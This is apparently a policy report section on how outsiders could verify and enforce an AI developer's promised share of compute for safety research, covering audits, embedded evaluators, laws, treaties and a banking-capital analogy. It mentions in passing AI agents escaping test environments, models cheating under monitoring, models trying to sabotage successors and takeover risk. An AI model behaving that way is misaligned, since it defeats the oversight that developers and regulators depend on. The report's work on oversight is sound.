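Anyone checking a safety share has to find out how much compute the developer used in total and how much of that went to safety research. The total is much easier to find, because only a few companies make advanced AI chips and a large data centre uses too much electricity to stay hidden for long. A checker needs the company's internal records and information from its staff to learn what the chips were used for and why.

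### What chips and cloud records show

Gan cites three studies on how much outsiders can check without that help. Sastry and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is fairly easy to detect and count. Shavit (2023) proposes chips that occasionally save a record of the model weights held in their memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training history that accounts for the records they find.

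If a developer with a million chips hid a training run on 50,000 of them, a random sample of 100 chips would have a more than 99 percent chance of including at least one from the hidden run. Sampling would therefore work well for enforcing a limit on large training runs, but poorly for enforcing a safety share, because a safety team that trains a model to lie in order to test whether the team can catch the lies uses chips in much the same way as a team testing a new training method.

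Cloud companies can tell whether rented chips are training a model or running a finished one, according to the third study, by Heim and colleagues (2024). In a big training run, thousands of chips exchange data constantly, while chips answering requests work more independently. Training used to be mostly R&D, and running finished models was mostly for customers. That is less true now that Anthropic has tens of thousands of AI agents doing research, because those agents are finished models too. Google and Meta also own most of their data centres, so no independent cloud company holds records of the work there.

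Serving customers leaves evidence outside the research department, in accounts, invoices and revenue, so the AI Futures Project's 70 percent minimum for customers is easier to check than its 25 percent minimum for safety. An auditor who could confirm only the customers' share would know that all research got at most 30 percent, but not how much of that went to safety.

| Means of checking | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
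|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and electricity use | How much compute exists | Who used it and for what |
| Logs saved on chips | Whether a large training run was declared | Why the developer ran it |
| Cloud records | Training or inference, and for which account | Whether research was for safety or capability |
| Embedded auditors | What a project was for, and whether its label fits | Anything the company withholds or redacts |
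| Staff reports | Breaches that the records hide | How much compute was involved |

### Staff who report breaches

The public learned that OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of compute only because staff spoke out. Chip counts couldn't have shown it.

The AI Futures Project thinks that whistleblower interviews and legal protection could be enough to verify a compute split if the penalties for cheating were harsh, though it would still prefer auditors. A large deception needs many people to keep quiet. If 20 employees know about the deception, and each has a 10 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 88 percent. If fear of retaliation cuts each person's chance to 2 percent, the chance of at least one report falls to 33 percent.

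In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. The company told CNBC that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed his account. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who believe Balesni are less likely to report a mislabelled project.

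### The access granted in autumn 2026

On 12 September, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Altman soon promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". The companies then had to agree on terms with the evaluators. As late as 5 October, both were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

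Ten days later Anthropic announced that METR had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started on that tier.

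METR probably has good enough access to check a safety share, but publishing the result might be harder. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to share publicly.

OpenAI's programme, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out on 16 November, is narrower. It has four assessors:

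- Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and plans a separate test of its monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
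- Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

None of these assignments covers how OpenAI divides its compute, so none would reveal whether the company is keeping its 20 percent pledge.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance and cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but concluded that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

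Suppose Apollo audited a safety share under the terms of its agreement with OpenAI, and a researcher told Apollo that a project filed under safety was really capability work. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right to explain limits an essential part of the agreement.

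Auditors also need a way to notice missing records. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits to OpenAI, after they had pointed out gaps. For a safety share, auditors can compare the records with the chip count. If a developer has 100 units of compute and its logs account for 92, the missing 8 units are more than the example developer's whole safety budget.

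### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic, published in November, is the best evidence so far of what deep access can achieve. Anthropic began arranging it before Amodei's September pledge, and it is separate from the embedded evaluations. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

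METR published its conclusions, but it reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, this included the analysis of what might stop progress from speeding up further. Anthropic told METR that it meant to remove information that could help other developers go faster. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought the company had made the right decision.

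His argument has some force, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research could help rivals do the same, which would make the danger worse. It applies much less to a safety share. A rival would learn very little about how to train a better model from the fact that 18 percent of R&D compute went to safety last quarter. Anthropic has already published a figure of this kind for one week in July. An auditor could confirm such a number and describe the definitions behind it while keeping the project records private, as accountants do when they sign a company's accounts.

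### One audit or two

A constant share needs a spending audit. The auditor adds up compute, checks a sample of projects and compares the result with the promised fraction. A rising share needs the same audit, plus a capability audit to establish how much the developer owes.

A capability audit requires much more judgement than a spending audit. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's benchmark estimate of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices in the analysis. METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the company had framed the questions. As the previous section described, developers can dispute a threshold even when everyone has the same data. Two auditors with the same definitions and logs should come much closer to agreement on a spending figure.

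Capability audits also have to be quicker than spending audits, because a developer that underspent can make up the difference later. If an auditor finds in March that a developer crossed a trigger in September, the developer has already used its new systems for six months with the smaller safety share.

The checks would need only a small staff. METR's study took about 28 person-weeks, so repeating it every quarter at five developers would take about 550 person-weeks a year, or roughly 12 full-time staff. Finding 12 qualified people who are independent of the companies would be harder than paying them. CNBC points out that nobody has settled who will fund evaluators.

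Auditing capabilities as well as spending also gives a developer a second way to cheat. If the spending audit is strict and the capability audit is weak, a developer can report its spending honestly and understate what its models can do, so the rule is about as strong as the weaker audit. Using dates or training compute as triggers would make the capability audit simpler.

A constant share also leaves a government less room for abuse. The AI Futures Project points out that compute rules apply to all frontier companies equally, while a government could use judgements about risk to punish a company it dislikes. Capability tests with published methods fall between the two, since they depend less on an official's opinion than risk assessments do.

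### Enforcement by companies

A company can enforce its own share through its board, or by tying executives' pay to it. Both depend on people who would also profit from breaking the promise. After the resignations and firings at OpenAI, Mowshowitz concluded that people determined to game a rule will succeed if the company lacks a strong safety culture. A contract with an outsider would be harder to break. A developer could commit a fixed amount of compute to a university or safety nonprofit, which could sue if the developer didn't deliver. This would work for only part of the share, because some experiments need the company's newest models, which outside researchers may not have access to.

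An agreement between companies would remove much of the fear of falling behind. The idea has some support. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. But competitors who agree to limit research may break antitrust law, so the companies would probably want the government's approval first. They would also need an auditor who applies the same definitions at every company. One measure under discussion in the autumn would prevent evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder for one team to compare safety shares across companies.

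### What the law requires

None of the main laws and accords that apply to frontier developers requires a safety share.

| Law or accord | What it requires | How it could support a safety share |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | A developer that put a share in its framework would have to keep to it |
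| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Published safety plans and fast incident reports | The same route, with a state office to oversee it |
| Illinois House Bill 3506, introduced in 2025 | The bill proposed annual reports by an outside auditor on whether a developer followed its safety protocol | An auditor could check a share that the protocol contained |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers of the riskiest general models assess and reduce severe risks | Regulators could ask for compute records under the code's duty to provide suitable resources |
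| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary internal controls and independent review | Companies could add a spending check to the review |

The California route depends on the developer choosing to include a share, and its penalties are weak, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent $5.93 billion on R&D and internal use in the first half of 2026, so falling one percentage point short of a promised share of that total would have saved it about $59 million. A fine of this size might embarrass a company, but the shortfall would still be profitable. SB 53 also protects some employees who report serious dangers or violations, which may matter more than the fines. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California has also sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that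 showed a loss of control.

The EU has the strongest tools for checking and enforcing a safety share, but it has not set a share that developers must meet. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine a general-purpose AI developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the limit would be $1.5 billion.

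The one-page White House accord calls for independent reviews but doesn't describe how companies should conduct them. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". OpenAI has presented its embedded assessments as support for its commitments under the accord, which suggests that companies will largely decide for themselves what the accord means.

Ordinary business law may be the quickest way to add a check. Accountants already examine how a listed company divides its spending. Some companies also hire them to check figures outside the accounts, such as greenhouse gas emissions, and a developer could have its safety share checked in the same way. If the developer then put a false figure in a stock-market filing, investors could sue. Accountants would still need help from AI researchers to judge what each project was for.

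A new national law could combine these pieces, with one definition, one auditor's report and penalties larger than the savings from cheating. The Institute for Progress doesn't propose a mandatory share, but several of its recommendations would help enforce one. It wants Congress to protect whistleblowers and to give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year, which is less than Anthropic spent on compute every two days in the first half of 2026.

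### Who loses if only one complies

On Gan's square-root assumption, if the example developer takes safety's one-third of R&D compute from capability research, it loses about 1.7 months of progress a year against a rival that doesn't. If all American developers do the same, they keep pace with each other but lose ground at that rate to unrestricted developers abroad. A six-month lead would last about three and a half years, and a one-year lead about seven. If the American developers instead gave half of their R&D compute to safety, the top step in the illustrative rising schedule, a six-month lead would last just under two years.

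These figures leave out how AI speeds up research, which could make a small lead grow or disappear much faster. They also assume that developers abroad progress independently. The AI Futures Project argues that Chinese companies partly depend on American work, because they train on the outputs of American models and steal American methods. Slower progress in the United States would give them less to copy, so the lead might last longer than calculated.

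Taking the safety compute from customers would protect research speed but reduce revenue. Either way, a developer that complies alone gives up research speed or revenue for a benefit that everyone shares. The Institute for Progress therefore wants any policy to avoid systematically disadvantaging cautious companies and countries. How much a national law affects competition depends heavily on how many of the leading developers it applies to.

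A treaty could reach all of them, but governments would then have to check each other. They could count chips, inspect data centres and sample logs for undeclared training runs. Checking a safety share would also mean letting a rival's inspectors read research plans, which few governments would accept. A treaty would be easier to verify if it limited large training runs or set a minimum share for customers. For safety research, the signatories could require publication of the results, as the AI Futures Project proposes for companies. Each government could then check the others' output without entering their laboratories.

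The tools for even the simpler checks are still at an early stage. The Institute for Progress recommends a consortium of CAISI and industry to build them, prizes for new methods, and a data centre designed so that outsiders can verify everything that runs in it. It also wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring compute without the other side's cooperation, and the US government to prepare joint verification measures through its AI dialogue with China.

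### A single international project

Governments could also run the most advanced research together instead of inspecting rival developers. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal report, written for the US State Department, concluded that inspectors couldn't reliably police separate national atomic programmes, and that an international authority should run the dangerous work itself. Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

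A joint AI project would have two large advantages in maintaining a safety share. The first is that it would have no rival to compete with. Gan's model caps every delay at 12 months to represent the risk that a competitor could overtake. A joint project could wait longer, or spend its first year on safety research alone. It would also have less reason to disguise capability work as safety, because that wouldn't give it an edge over anyone.

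A joint project would also have one budget and one set of logs for auditors to check, and it would free a lot of compute by reducing duplicate research. Suppose three developers each have the example split of 45 units for customers, 50 for capability research and 5 for safety research, and their capability research mostly duplicates the others'. A joint project could keep giving customers 135 units and match the pace of one developer with 50 units of capability research. That would leave 115 of the 300 units for safety, up from 15. Real developers don't duplicate each other completely, so the saving would be smaller, but it could still be several times the current amount of safety compute.

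If someone built a secret project outside the agreement, there would be a rival again, so governments would still have to count chips. Governments that wanted a return on their money, or scientists who wanted to see the next model, could also push from inside to move faster.

The project's largest weakness is that the same managers would set the safety share and judge how dangerous the systems were. Under a rising share, they would decide whether their own work had reached the level that required them to slow it down. Companies have this conflict too, but outsiders can compare them with each other. When METR included models from all developers in its benchmark analysis, its estimate of the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. With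 only one project, nobody could have made that comparison and found the discrepancy.

A constant share would be easier to protect in this setting. The governments could write it into the founding agreement, and the managers couldn't lower it by deciding that the danger was small. A rising share would need a second team, with its own chips and access to every model, that answered to the governments rather than the project's managers. That team would need people as skilled as the project's own researchers, and the project would already have hired most people with those skills.

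## Combining a constant floor with capability triggers

A developer or a government doesn't have to choose between a constant share and a rising one. Under a combined rule, safety always gets a minimum share of compute, and it gets more once the developer's systems pass a trigger:

required share = the higher of the floor and the share that the capability schedule sets.

The floor doesn't depend on any capability test, so it still applies if a developer misses or hides the fact that a system has crossed a capability threshold. The triggers raise safety's share of computing power if systems become dangerous faster than the people who chose the floor expected. Bengio and colleagues asked for a constant share and for capability-based safeguards in the same paper, but they didn't combine the two into one rule.

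### A plan in stages

The AI Futures Project published the fullest combined plan in August 2026, as a set of tentative proposals for the US government. It had spent most of a week on the plan and expected to have a more robust version within a few months. The government would start with rules that are easy to enforce and move towards rules that could reduce risk more but are harder to administer well.

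The plan recommends piloting a safety minimum immediately. Companies would give at least 5 to 20 percent of all their compute to published safety research while the government and outside auditors worked out the details of the publication rule. The authors disagree about whether strict limits on capability research would be good today, but they all support a moderate pilot. They worry that a government waiting for a milestone may change its mind before AI reaches it, or that people may agree AI has reached the milestone only after it has reached more dangerous ones. Both are good reasons to combine any set of triggers with a constant floor.

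The paper also describes drawbacks of slowing research early. Doing so delays the automation of coding more than it lengthens the takeoff period that follows, which is a poor trade if most of the danger comes during takeoff. It may also reduce the American lead over China, although better security against theft could offset that.

The strict minimums would take effect roughly when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. At least 70 percent of compute would then serve outside customers and at least 25 percent would go to published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research.

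Suppose the example developer, with 100 units of compute, takes the pilot share from capability research. At 5 percent, the only change is that it has to publish. At 20 percent, capability research falls from 50 units to 35 and, under Gan's square-root assumption, runs at about 84 percent of its original speed. The strict minimums then raise safety only from 20 units to 25, but they cut capability research from 35 units to 5, which slows it to about 32 percent of its original speed. In this plan, the capability milestone mainly triggers a limit on capability research.

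The government would then adjust the minimums as it measured the capabilities of the companies' models. The plan suggests using a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index but gives no formula for the adjustment. Small changes would matter a lot when capability research has little compute. One more unit makes the research about 10 percent faster when it has 5 units, but 1 percent faster when it has 50. A company with 5 units that hid another 5 in its customer traffic would double its compute for capability research and speed up that research by 41 percent. Auditors would therefore have to be much more accurate under the strict minimums than under the pilot.

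The paper concedes that companies may game the tests, that publication may make the safety work less relevant, and that most of the extra time comes while systems are still fairly weak.

The plan has two other options. If dangerous capabilities seem close and no auditors are ready, the government could order a temporary pause by requiring companies to use all their compute for outside customers. A company might still generate training data for later use during the pause, and its staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. The government could also replace the strict minimums with the nine-month rule, which lets companies use only older models for AI research. Exemptions for safety work and testing would be desirable, but companies might exploit them.

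### The risk ceiling

In the last stage, several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate how likely each company's operations are to cause an irreversible AI takeover over a coming period. The government would set a limit on the weighted average of these estimates. A company with a strong safety case could advance faster, while one that caught its models trying to sabotage their successors would have to fix the problem before advancing further.

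The paper's example is a cap of about 1 percent a month, which comes from spreading a total risk of 40 percent over three companies. The arithmetic works if the takeoff lasts 18 months. A 40 percent risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.6), or 0.51, and dividing that by 54 company-months gives 0.95 percent. But a ceiling would probably lengthen the takeoff. If it lasted 30 months, the average would have to stay below 0.6 percent a month to keep the total risk at 40 percent.

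The paper acknowledges that even a 1 percent risk per month is enormous. It compares this with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. One percent a month is about 14 in a million per hour, which is about 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the outcome would be much worse.

Assessors may misjudge the risk or bend to pressure, and the paper also warns that a badly run ceiling could crowd out rules that are harder to game. Outside assessments so far haven't included numerical estimates of takeover risk. Takeover is also hard to define. If the definition required a billion deaths, governments might lose the power to intervene long before it was met. An earlier marker, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's data centre, would be more useful but is still vague.

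The plan doesn't specify whether the 25 percent safety minimum would stay in force under the ceiling. Keeping it would protect long-run alignment research, which a cap on near-term risk may neglect.

### Flat and risk-weighted rules for banks

No government has tried this combination on AI developers, but bank regulators have used something similar for more than a decade. A bank funds its loans mostly with borrowed money, including deposits, and partly with its shareholders' money, which regulators call capital. If a bank has lent 100 and 8 of that came from its shareholders, it can lose 8 and still repay everyone else. Regulators therefore set a minimum for capital, which they can measure against two totals.

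The leverage ratio divides capital by all of a bank's assets and similar commitments, however safe they are. With a 3 percent minimum, a bank with assets of 100 needs capital of 3. A risk-weighted ratio first multiplies each asset by a weight that reflects its risk. Under an 8 percent requirement, a loan of 100 needs capital of 8 if its weight is 100 percent, and 4 if its weight is 50 percent. The leverage ratio works like a constant safety share, and the risk-weighted ratio like a share that rises with danger.

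International rules from 1988 sorted assets into a few broad classes with fixed weights. Two loans in the same class needed the same capital, so a bank could earn more by making the riskier one. The Basel II rules, which came into use in 2007, were supposed to fix this by letting a bank estimate the risk of each corporate loan with its own models, once the national supervisor had approved them.

### What the German banks reported

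*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used the German central bank's register of large loans to check whether banks' estimates were accurate. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, the 45 that adopted the new approach made about half the loans.

The comparison was possible because supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, over several years. Meanwhile, each bank estimated the chance that each of its corporate borrowers would default within a year, but the estimates affected its capital requirement only for the groups that supervisors had approved. The researchers could therefore compare two banks' estimates for the same firm in the same year, when only one of the banks could lower its capital requirement with a low estimate.

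The bank that could save capital reported a chance of default 22 to 29 percent lower. Actual defaults from 2008 to 2012 point the same way:

| Loans from the 45 banks | Average predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Average interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate set the capital requirement | 1.8% | 2.6% | 8.8% |
| Estimate didn't set it | 2.6% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

The banks charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew about the risk. The error was largest where a small change in the estimate saved the most capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest predictions, banks predicted an average default rate of 0.06 percent, and the actual rate was 0.53 percent. Banks needed capital equal to 1.9 percent of unsecured lending in that group, and would have needed 6.1 percent if the estimates had matched the defaults. Across all the loans under the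 new approach, required capital would have been €34.7 billion, or 76 percent, higher.

Banks with less spare capital also gave lower estimates for the same firm in the same year. If AI developers behave similarly, those with the narrowest lead or the tightest budget will report the lowest capabilities.

Behn and colleagues found that banks did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers as soon as their models were approved, a change supervisors might have expected to catch. The gap came mainly from new loans. The approved models ranked borrowers from safe to risky better than the unapproved ones did, but their estimates of risk were too low. A capability test could fail in the same way, ranking ten AI models correctly but wrongly placing all ten below the trigger.

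The researchers don't accuse the banks of fraud. Part of the gap could have arisen unintentionally, because the bank with the most optimistic model for a borrower is the most likely to win that borrower's business. The researchers also don't conclude that the reform did more harm than good, since the banks that adopted it increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to the others, which may have helped some firms. They doubt that models supplied by supervisors would have solved the problem, because banks would have adapted to those too.

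### The 3 percent backstop

Regulators had decided on a flat minimum before this evidence appeared. The Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2010) introduced the leverage ratio after the financial crisis, partly to protect against "model risk and measurement error". According to the committee's *Basel III leverage ratio framework and disclosure requirements* (2014), many banks had built up too much debt while apparently keeping strong risk-based ratios. The committee began testing a 3 percent minimum in 2013 and planned to make it a formal requirement in 2018.

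The two minimums apply together, so a bank has to meet whichever is higher. Ignoring some differences in what counts as capital, the 8 percent rule requires less than the flat rule once a bank's average risk weight falls below 37.5 percent. Below that point, lower risk estimates don't reduce the capital the bank must hold.

A backstop like this limits an error but does not fully correct it. If a German bank had held only loans from the group with the lowest predictions, a 3 percent minimum would have raised its capital from 1.9 to 3 per 100, about a quarter of the way to the 6.1 it needed.

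*Whose leverage ratio is it anyway?*, an article on the news site Risk.net, cites a Basel Committee study in which the flat rule, the leverage ratio, was the most constraining requirement at 59 percent of European banks and 25 percent of banks in the Americas. For those banks, swapping a risky asset for a safe one doesn't reduce the capital they need. Similarly, if an AI floor is above the schedule at every capability level that systems are likely to reach, the triggers have no effect and the combined rule is just a constant share.

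Banks have found ways around the flat rule as well. ABA Banking Journal's *Basel Proposes New Leverage Ratio Disclosure Requirements* (2018) reports that the committee proposed extra disclosures because banks were cutting back some transactions around reporting dates to make their leverage ratios look better. An AI developer could do the equivalent by filling its safety team's queue in the last week of each quarter. Reporting averages from daily logs would prevent this.

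Relabelling also has a close parallel in bank regulation. Before the financial crisis, countries defined capital differently, and some banks met their minimums with capital that absorbed losses poorly. Basel III required most of the best-quality capital to be common shares and retained profits. The weak definition had undermined both flat and risk-weighted minimums, because capital is the numerator in both ratios. Similarly, an AI floor and its triggers would both count safety compute, so a loose definition of safety would weaken both.

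Basel III also includes a trigger that lets regulators require banks to hold extra capital when lending in the economy grows too fast. The Basel Committee set this extra requirement at zero for normal times. A government could similarly raise an AI safety floor temporarily when research speeds up sharply.

In 2017 the committee revised how banks calculate risk weights and limited how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. Money and Banking's *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements* (2018) argued that the revisions made regulation needlessly complex, and that if banks held too little capital, regulators should simply raise the requirement. For AI, the equivalent would be to raise the floor instead of writing better triggers. That would be the better course for a government that doubts it can measure capability, though it would slow developers or raise their costs even if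 the danger never came.

### Why loans are easier to check than AI risk

Because firms default often, Behn and colleagues had enough data to show that the banks' estimates were wrong. Their sample of loans under the new approach contains about 6,200 defaults. Nobody has comparable data for AI catastrophes, and collecting it would require many catastrophes to happen.

Suppose assessors put a company's monthly risk of causing a catastrophe at 0.5 percent when it is really 1 percent. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 94 percent at the lower risk and 89 percent at the higher one, so a regulator who saw such a year would learn almost nothing about which figure was right. This is a much bigger problem for a risk ceiling than for a safety share, because the ceiling depends directly on the estimate.

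Capability triggers are somewhat easier to check. After a developer releases a model, outsiders can test it and compare their results with the scores the developer reported beforehand. A regulator could find out within months that a company had been understating its models' capabilities. The check wouldn't work for models that the company keeps internal, and it wouldn't show whether the trigger was set at the right level of danger.

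Smaller accidents happen often enough to count. Agents escape test environments, and monitors catch them cheating. But a developer with good monitors will record more incidents than a careless one, and it isn't clear how the number of small accidents relates to the chance of a catastrophe.

Capital also differs from safety research in that it absorbs losses after a loan fails, and a bank that runs short can often raise more. Safety research helps only if it comes early enough to prevent the failure. A late AI trigger is therefore worse than a late increase in capital, and the case for a substantial floor is stronger than in banking.

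### Three rules in four situations

The comparison below uses the four-year example from the case for a rising share, in which R&D compute doubles each year from 1 unit to 8. The developer actually reaches the two triggers at the start of the third and fourth years. The combined rule adds a 20 percent floor to the illustrative schedule, so safety's share of R&D compute starts at 20 percent instead of 10, then rises to 25 and 50 percent. For the example developer, 20 percent of R&D compute is 11 percent of all compute, within the proposed pilot's range.

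| Situation | Constant one-third | Illustrative schedule | 20% floor plus schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest measurement | 5.0 units for safety | 5.3 units | 5.6 units |
| Both triggers noticed six months late | 5.0 units | 4.0 units | 4.5 units |
| A third of safety compute relabelled | 3.3 units | 3.5 units | 3.7 units |
| A rival that doesn't comply | 6.9 months of lead lost | 4.3 months lost | 5.7 months lost |

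Developers that measure honestly provide about the same amount of safety compute under all three rules, so the choice depends mostly on what goes wrong. Late triggers reduce safety compute by a quarter under the schedule and by a fifth under the combined rule. The floor helps little in the last year, when most of the compute is at stake, because the developer already owes at least 25 percent by then. The combined rule gives safety more than a constant one-third if the triggers are up to about three months late, while the schedule alone does so only up to about six weeks.

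The floor matters much more if the triggers never fire, either because the danger doesn't come or because the developer hides it well. In that case, safety gets 1.5 units over the four years under the schedule, 3 under the combined rule and 5 under the constant share.

Relabelling cuts the real computing power for safety by a third under every rule. If the triggers are also six months late, the constant share gives safety 3.3 real units, the combined rule 3 and the schedule 2.7. A regulator who expects both failures would therefore do best with the constant share or a higher floor.

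With a floor of one-third and the same 50 percent step at the top, safety gets 6.3 units under honest measurement and 5.7 if the triggers are late. Both amounts are more than the constant share provides, but the developer loses 8.3 months of lead to a rival that ignores the rule.

The table totals compute without regard to when safety researchers get it. In the first two years, they get 1 unit from the constant share, 0.6 from the combined rule and 0.3 from the schedule. The totals understate the value of the constant share if Gan is right that safety compute does more good early, and of the other two rules if late research is far more productive.

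The figures for the rival assume that all the compute comes out of capability research, and they leave out how better AI speeds up research. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the American frontier and would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The project would let American companies speed up again if China were about to overtake them.

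Suppose the developer starts with a four-month lead and goes back to its original 9.1 percent safety share once the lead is gone. Under the constant share, the lead lasts about 28 months, ending before R&D compute reaches its largest size, and safety gets 2.4 units over the four years. Under the schedule, the lead lasts almost 47 months and safety gets 5 units. Under the combined rule, the lead lasts 41 months and safety gets 3.8 units, but the safety team loses its 50 percent share less than six months after receiving it.
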